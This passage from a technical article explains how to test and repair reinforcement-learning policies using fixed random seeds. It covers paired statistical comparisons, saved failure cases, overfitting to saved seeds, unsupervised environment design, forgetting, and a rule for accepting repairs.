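V measures how much the true gap between the policies varies from seed to seed. W measures the noise from the agents' choices. It is the average over seeds of q_A(1 − q_A) + q_B(1 − q_B), where q_A and q_B are the failure rates of A and B on a seed. Repeating runs on the same seeds reduces only the noise from the agents' choices, while adding seeds also reduces the noise from differences between seeds.

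Suppose V = 0.04, W = 0.20, and there is time for 100 runs of each policy. One run on each of 100 seeds gives a standard error of 4.9 points, while five runs on each of 20 seeds give 6.3 points. Using more seeds is therefore better for estimating the average gap, unless preparing a new scene takes much longer than repeating an old one.

A tester who repeats runs should average them within each seed and treat that average as one observation. Counting the 20 seeds with five runs each as 100 independent comparisons would make the result look more precise than it is. McNemar's test doesn't fit these averages, because the difference on a seed may be a fraction. The tester can instead use a *paired t-test*, which checks whether the differences average zero, allowing for how much they vary. Patterson and colleagues explain that this test can detect differences that a tester would miss by checking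 whether the two policies' separate intervals overlap.

Comparing policies on one particular seed requires repeated runs. If A fails on 60% of its runs on that seed and B on 40%, estimating the difference with a standard error of 5 percentage points requires 192 runs of each policy. Because all of these runs share one environment draw, they can confirm that B does better on that seed but not that A has a fault.

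Sharing environment seeds helps less when most of the noise comes from the agent. In Ahmed and Khalil's desk-lamp task without the page of hints, 88% of the variance came from differences between trials on the same seed. If a second agent's results varied in the same way, sharing seeds could reduce the variance of the measured difference by at most about 12%, so a tester would need nearly as many trials as with separate seeds.

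## What happens when a policy is repaired or trained on its failing seeds?

A failing seed is useful even if it doesn't reveal a fault. Replaying it reproduces every step of the run exactly, which helps engineers find the decision that went wrong. The seed can also serve as a starting point for more training or as a *regression test*, which engineers rerun after every change to check that an old failure hasn't come back. Replaying a seed doesn't change the policy, but training on it, or choosing repairs by their results on it, favours policies that do well on that seed and may do worse on others.

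### Saving failures as tests

A saved case needs to include the starting state, the seed and the simulator version. If a simulator update adds one random draw, the same seed may produce different traffic, and a repaired policy may pass only because the truck that caused the original failure is no longer there. The engineer can check for this by rerunning the old policy after every update. If the old policy no longer fails, the case is out of date.

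Engineers usually collect such cases for one policy. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build a collection that tests many policies. Each test case is a state plus a random key, which fixes all the simulator's random numbers as a seed does.

1. Take a candidate case from any tool that searches for failures.
2. Run a set of trained policies on it.
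3. Discard the case if every policy fails, since it may be unsolvable. Otherwise, record the share of policies that fail as its difficulty.
4. Sort the case into a group, based on how much the policies' runs differ and how unsure the policies are of their actions. Keep only the hardest case in each group.

Grouping the cases keeps the collection from filling up with copies of one problem. In a simplified Space Invaders, policies saw only 2.3 different observations per case in the 2,500 hardest cases, compared with 30.9 in the grouped collection.

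Betten and colleagues tried the method on four simplified Atari games, counting a failure if the game ended within ten steps. In one experiment, they collected at least 20,000 failures of a single strong policy in each game and used 15 policies to select cases from them. They then ran 20 other policies on the selected cases and on a baseline collection selected using one policy.

| Game | Failures that another policy avoided | Failure rate on the baseline cases | Increase with 15 policies |
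|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 74% | 42% | about 5 points |
| Breakout | 63% | 24% | about 17 points |
| Seaquest | 89% | 50% | about 11 points |
| Space Invaders | 38% | 88% | about 6 points |

The cases chosen by several policies were harder in every game. But a hard case isn't necessarily a fair one, because each case has only one key. Suppose 14 of the 15 policies go left on the two-lane road and one goes right. A case with the truck on the left gets a difficulty of 14/15, and a case with the truck on the right gets 1/15. The method would favor the first case, even though the sound policies that failed it were just unlucky. This problem doesn't arise in Breakout, because nothing random happens during a run. In the other games, rerunning each state with new keys would show which cases depend on luck.

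### A repair that passes every saved seed

If an engineer repairs "always left" by making it always go right, the new policy passes every saved seed, but the failure rate rises from 10% to 30%. The old policy failed on every saved seed, so no repair can do worse on those seeds, and testing on them can't detect the increase.

Trying many repairs makes a misleading pass more likely. Suppose a policy fails on 10% of seeds, and the saved seeds are no harder for it than any others. It has about a 12% chance of passing 20 saved seeds. If an engineer tries 20 such policies and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes every saved seed is about 93%.

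Ng and Jordan, in *PEGASUS* (2000), worked out when a policy chosen on a fixed set of random numbers will also do well on new ones. Their method draws m *scenarios*, each consisting of a starting state and a list of random numbers for the chance events. It runs every candidate policy on the same scenarios and picks the one with the best average result. Let V(π) be the true value of policy π and V̂(π) its average over the scenarios. If V̂ is within ε of V for every candidate, then the chosen policy π̂ is nearly as good as the best candidate π\*:

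V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − ε ≥ V̂(π\*) − ε ≥ V(π\*) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because π̂ has the highest average.

Ng and Jordan then bound how many scenarios are needed for V̂ to be this accurate with probability at least 1 − δ. With two possible actions, the number grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, log(1/δ), the effective length of a run and the *VC dimension* of the set of candidates. The VC dimension is the largest number of states on which the candidates can produce every possible combination of actions. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the environment, so a simple set of policies needs few scenarios even in a complicated environment.

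For pass-or-fail runs and a fixed list of N candidates, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a concrete number:

m ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 5 percentage points and δ = 5%, measuring one policy takes 738 scenarios. Ng and Jordan's first experiment searched 65,536 policies for crossing a small grid, and comparing that many takes 2,956 scenarios, only four times as many. These are worst-case figures, and the grid experiment found good policies with far fewer scenarios. In another experiment, their method used just 30 scenarios to find a policy that could ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometre away. Its longest route in 500 test rides was about 1.07 kilometres, while the policies from earlier work took routes of about 7 kilometres.

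The guarantee requires scenarios drawn at random, so it doesn't cover a collection of saved failures. It also weakens as the set of candidate policies becomes more complex. The bicycle policy had 30 adjustable numbers, but a large neural network may have millions, and the guarantee may then require more scenarios than anyone could run.

Even very simple policies can fit the scenarios by chance if the simulator is complicated enough. Ng and Jordan construct a game with a single decision and infinitely many actions. Every action wins half the time, but each wins on a different set of random numbers. Whatever scenarios the tester draws, some action wins on all of them. A policy that always takes this action gets a perfect score on the saved scenarios and loses half of all new games. They restore the guarantee for infinitely many actions by adding conditions, including a limit on how much a small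 change in the state or the random numbers can change the next state.

### Memorising a game

A policy can also pass a fixed seed by memorising what happens on it. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) studies this in a collection of Atari games. In the collection's original form, nearly every game always started in the same state, and the same actions always had the same result. The paper tests the Brute, a program that records the action sequences it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally tries a random change.

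In the game Asterix, the Brute scored 6,909, while DQN, a neural network method, scored 3,501. The team then added *sticky actions*, which gave the game a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's score fell to 308, and DQN's fell only to 3,123. Across all five games tested, the Brute lost at least 62% of its score, while DQN lost at most 11%.

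Varying the starting state doesn't solve the problem. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* notes that methods like the Brute still do well when a game begins after a random number of idle moves, or at a random point in a human's game, because everything after the start is predictable. A policy could memorise a large set of saved cases if each starting state always came with the same seed. The tester can detect this by running the saved states on fresh seeds.

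### Training on states instead of draws

Training on saved failures can distort a policy even if the policy memorises none of them. Suppose a share x of training runs on the two-lane road replay the seeds on which "always left" crashed, and the rest use fresh seeds. Going left fails on x + 0.1(1 − x) of these runs, and going right fails on 0.3(1 − x). When x exceeds one sixth, going right looks better in training, although it is the worse policy.

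Keeping the starting state but drawing new chance events avoids this. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) train this way in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*. They store states where testing suggests that the policy does worse than it could, and use them as extra starting points, without storing the random draws from the test runs.

Before training, their fuzzer creates a pool of 500 or 1,000 pairs of states, each containing a state and an easier version of it. At regular intervals, the test runs the current policy several times from both states. It reports a bug in the easier state if the policy earned less there in every repetition. Later training runs start from a reported state with probability

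p = α(1 − Δ),

where Δ measures how much the reward has been changing from run to run, and α is 0.5 in five of the six games and 0.35 in the other. At most half of the runs therefore start from reported states, and fewer do when training is unstable. With fixed draws, a share of one half would be well above the one sixth that ruins the policy on the two-lane road.

The team compared this method with ordinary training in six games, with five training runs per method. To separate the effect on bugs from the effect on reward, they compared policies with similar average rewards.

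| Game | Effect on the number of bugs |
|---|---|
| LunarLander | Clear reduction |
| Highway | Clear reduction |
| Go To Object | Modest reduction, mainly among the best policies |
| Dynamic Obstacle | Modest reduction |
| Intersection | Mixed, with more bugs in one reward range |
| BipedalWalker | Mixed, with little change in most reward ranges |

High-reward policies became slightly rarer, but the method still produced some of the best policies in every game. The team warns that a policy may overfit if testing finds only a few bug states, so they used the lower α in Go To Object.

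The bug counts may overstate the improvement, because the tests used the same pool of states that supplied the extra starting points. Testing on a fresh pool would show whether the policy had also improved on other states. Each run from a stored state must also redraw whatever the agent can't see, as in tests on fresh seeds.

### When a program chooses the training levels

Some training methods choose difficult situations automatically. In *unsupervised environment design*, a program generates *levels*, which are versions of an environment, such as mazes with different walls. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, a method that chooses levels much as a same-seed comparison flags failures. Two agents play the same level, and the generator's reward is the second agent's reward minus the first's,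 which is zero on an impossible level because both agents fail.

This difference estimates the first agent's *regret*, how far it falls short of the best possible result. Agents trained with PAIRED solved one difficult test maze in 40% of trials and another in 18%. Agents trained on random levels solved neither, and agents trained on levels designed only to make them fail solved them in 10% and 0% of trials.

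PAIRED compares the second agent's best run on a level with the first agent's average, which gives the second agent some hindsight. Suppose both agents succeed half the time and play four runs each. At least one of the second agent's runs will succeed 94% of the time, so the measured gap averages 44 percentage points even though the agents are equally good. The generator could therefore earn a reward for levels that depend on luck.

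Dennis and colleagues prove that minimizing the worst regret leads to a policy that succeeds on every solvable level, if such a policy exists. No such policy exists for the two-lane road if each position of the hidden truck counts as a separate level. The policy with the smallest worst regret would pick a lane by tossing a coin and would crash on 20% of draws, twice the lowest possible rate.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, analyse this problem using the example of a car that can't detect black ice. If training concentrates on icy roads, the car may learn to drive too slowly everywhere. Changing how often a condition appears in training can change the best action when the condition is hidden, but it does no harm if the agent can tell from its observations which condition it faces.

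The simplest correction, which they call *naive grounding*, lets the program choose the visible parts of a level but draws the hidden parts at their real frequencies. With this correction, however, the agent gets little practice on ice. Their own method, SAMPLR, lets the program choose icy roads but corrects what the agent learns from them.

1. Work out how likely each hidden condition would be in reality, given what the agent has observed so far.
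2. Draw a condition using those probabilities and place it in a second copy of the simulator.
3. Apply the agent's action there, and train on the resulting reward and next state.

The agent therefore visits unusual situations but learns from outcomes with realistic odds. SAMPLR requires a simulator that can return to any state, and either the real frequencies or estimates of them.

Jiang and colleagues tested four methods on simulated Formula 1 tracks. In the realistic setting, each section of track had about a 6% chance of ice on average. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

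| Training method | Realistic amount of ice | Ice on 40% of sections |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 581 | 95 |
| High-regret levels, uncorrected | 543 | 43 |
| High-regret levels, naive grounding | 618 | 75 |
| High-regret levels, SAMPLR | 616 | 195 |

The uncorrected method did worst in both settings because it gave the car too little practice on ice, not because it made the car too cautious. It favoured ice-free tracks, where higher scores allowed larger regret. Selecting levels by a performance gap can therefore make a chance event either too rare or too common in training.

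Later work has looked for better ways to choose levels. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) discusses *regret stagnation*, where chance or hidden information keeps regret from falling further, so the measure no longer shows where the agent can improve. A popular alternative is *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this measure. But learnability is highest when p is one half, so a level that depends on guessing a coin toss gets the top score even though the agent can learn nothing from it. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that existing estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels, and report better results with a new estimate.

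### Forgetting what used to work

A repair can also damage abilities that the saved failures don't test. *CARVE* (2026) tested one policy on two kinds of cases, using the same 100 of each kind after every round of training. Training on the first kind raised its successes on that kind from 16 to 80, but training on the second kind alone then reduced them to 22. The policy lost 61 of its earlier successes and gained 3 new ones, a split far too uneven to be chance. The fixed set of cases revealed this loss because it included cases the policy had once passed.

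The training score may not show the loss. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) trained an agent to fix software bugs and retired some tasks during training. When the agent later retried those tasks, the share it solved in all four attempts had fallen from about 87% to about 70%. The training score couldn't show this drop because it covered only tasks still in use.

Mixing old situations into the new training can help a policy keep its earlier skills. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned four kinds of parking one after another. Two of the three learning algorithms quickly lost the first skill when the task changed. The third kept it for longer because it continued to train on stored experience from earlier tasks.

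### A rule for accepting a repair

Testing a repaired policy on both saved and fresh seeds can show whether a known failure is gone and whether the policy has improved overall. *BetaMem* (2026), which repairs the rules a robot uses to manage its memory, combines similar checks. A repair must do well on an independent regression set and achieve a prespecified gain on the type of failure it targets. It then goes through a limited trial, and the old version remains available.

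For a policy tested on seeds, an engineer could use the following rule. The numbers are examples to fix before testing the repair.

1. **Check the saved cases.** Run the old policy on every saved failure, and set aside those that no longer occur.
2. **Replay the rest with the repaired policy.** Reject the repair if it fails a case in which nothing random happens after the start and another policy is known to succeed. Inspect any other failure, but don't reject the repair for it.
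3. **Test the repaired states.** Run both policies on at least 100 fresh seeds from the states that the repair is meant to fix. Require the new policy to fail less often, with a p-value below 5% in McNemar's test.
4. **Test ordinary driving.** Run both policies on 2,000 fresh seeds from ordinary starting states. Accept the repair only if the data rule out a rise in the failure rate of more than 0.5 percentage points.

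For the last step, let x be the number of seeds on which only the repaired policy fails, y the number on which only the old one fails, and n the total. The upper 95% limit on the change in the failure rate is approximately

(x − y)/n + 1.645 × √(x + y − (x − y)²/n) / n.

If x = 12 and y = 30, the measured change is −0.9 points and the upper limit is about −0.4, so the repair passes. If x and y are both 20, the measured change is zero, but the upper limit is 0.52, so the repair narrowly fails. The engineer should repeat this step for each important type of situation, because an average can hide a large loss in one of them.

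If "always left" were replaced with "always right", the new policy would pass the replay of saved failures but almost certainly fail on fresh seeds from the same state.

Each new attempt at a repair needs fresh seeds, as does a comparison policy chosen for its results. The used seeds, including those the policy passed, can go into the saved collection. Repeated attempts also require stricter thresholds, as does testing many states.
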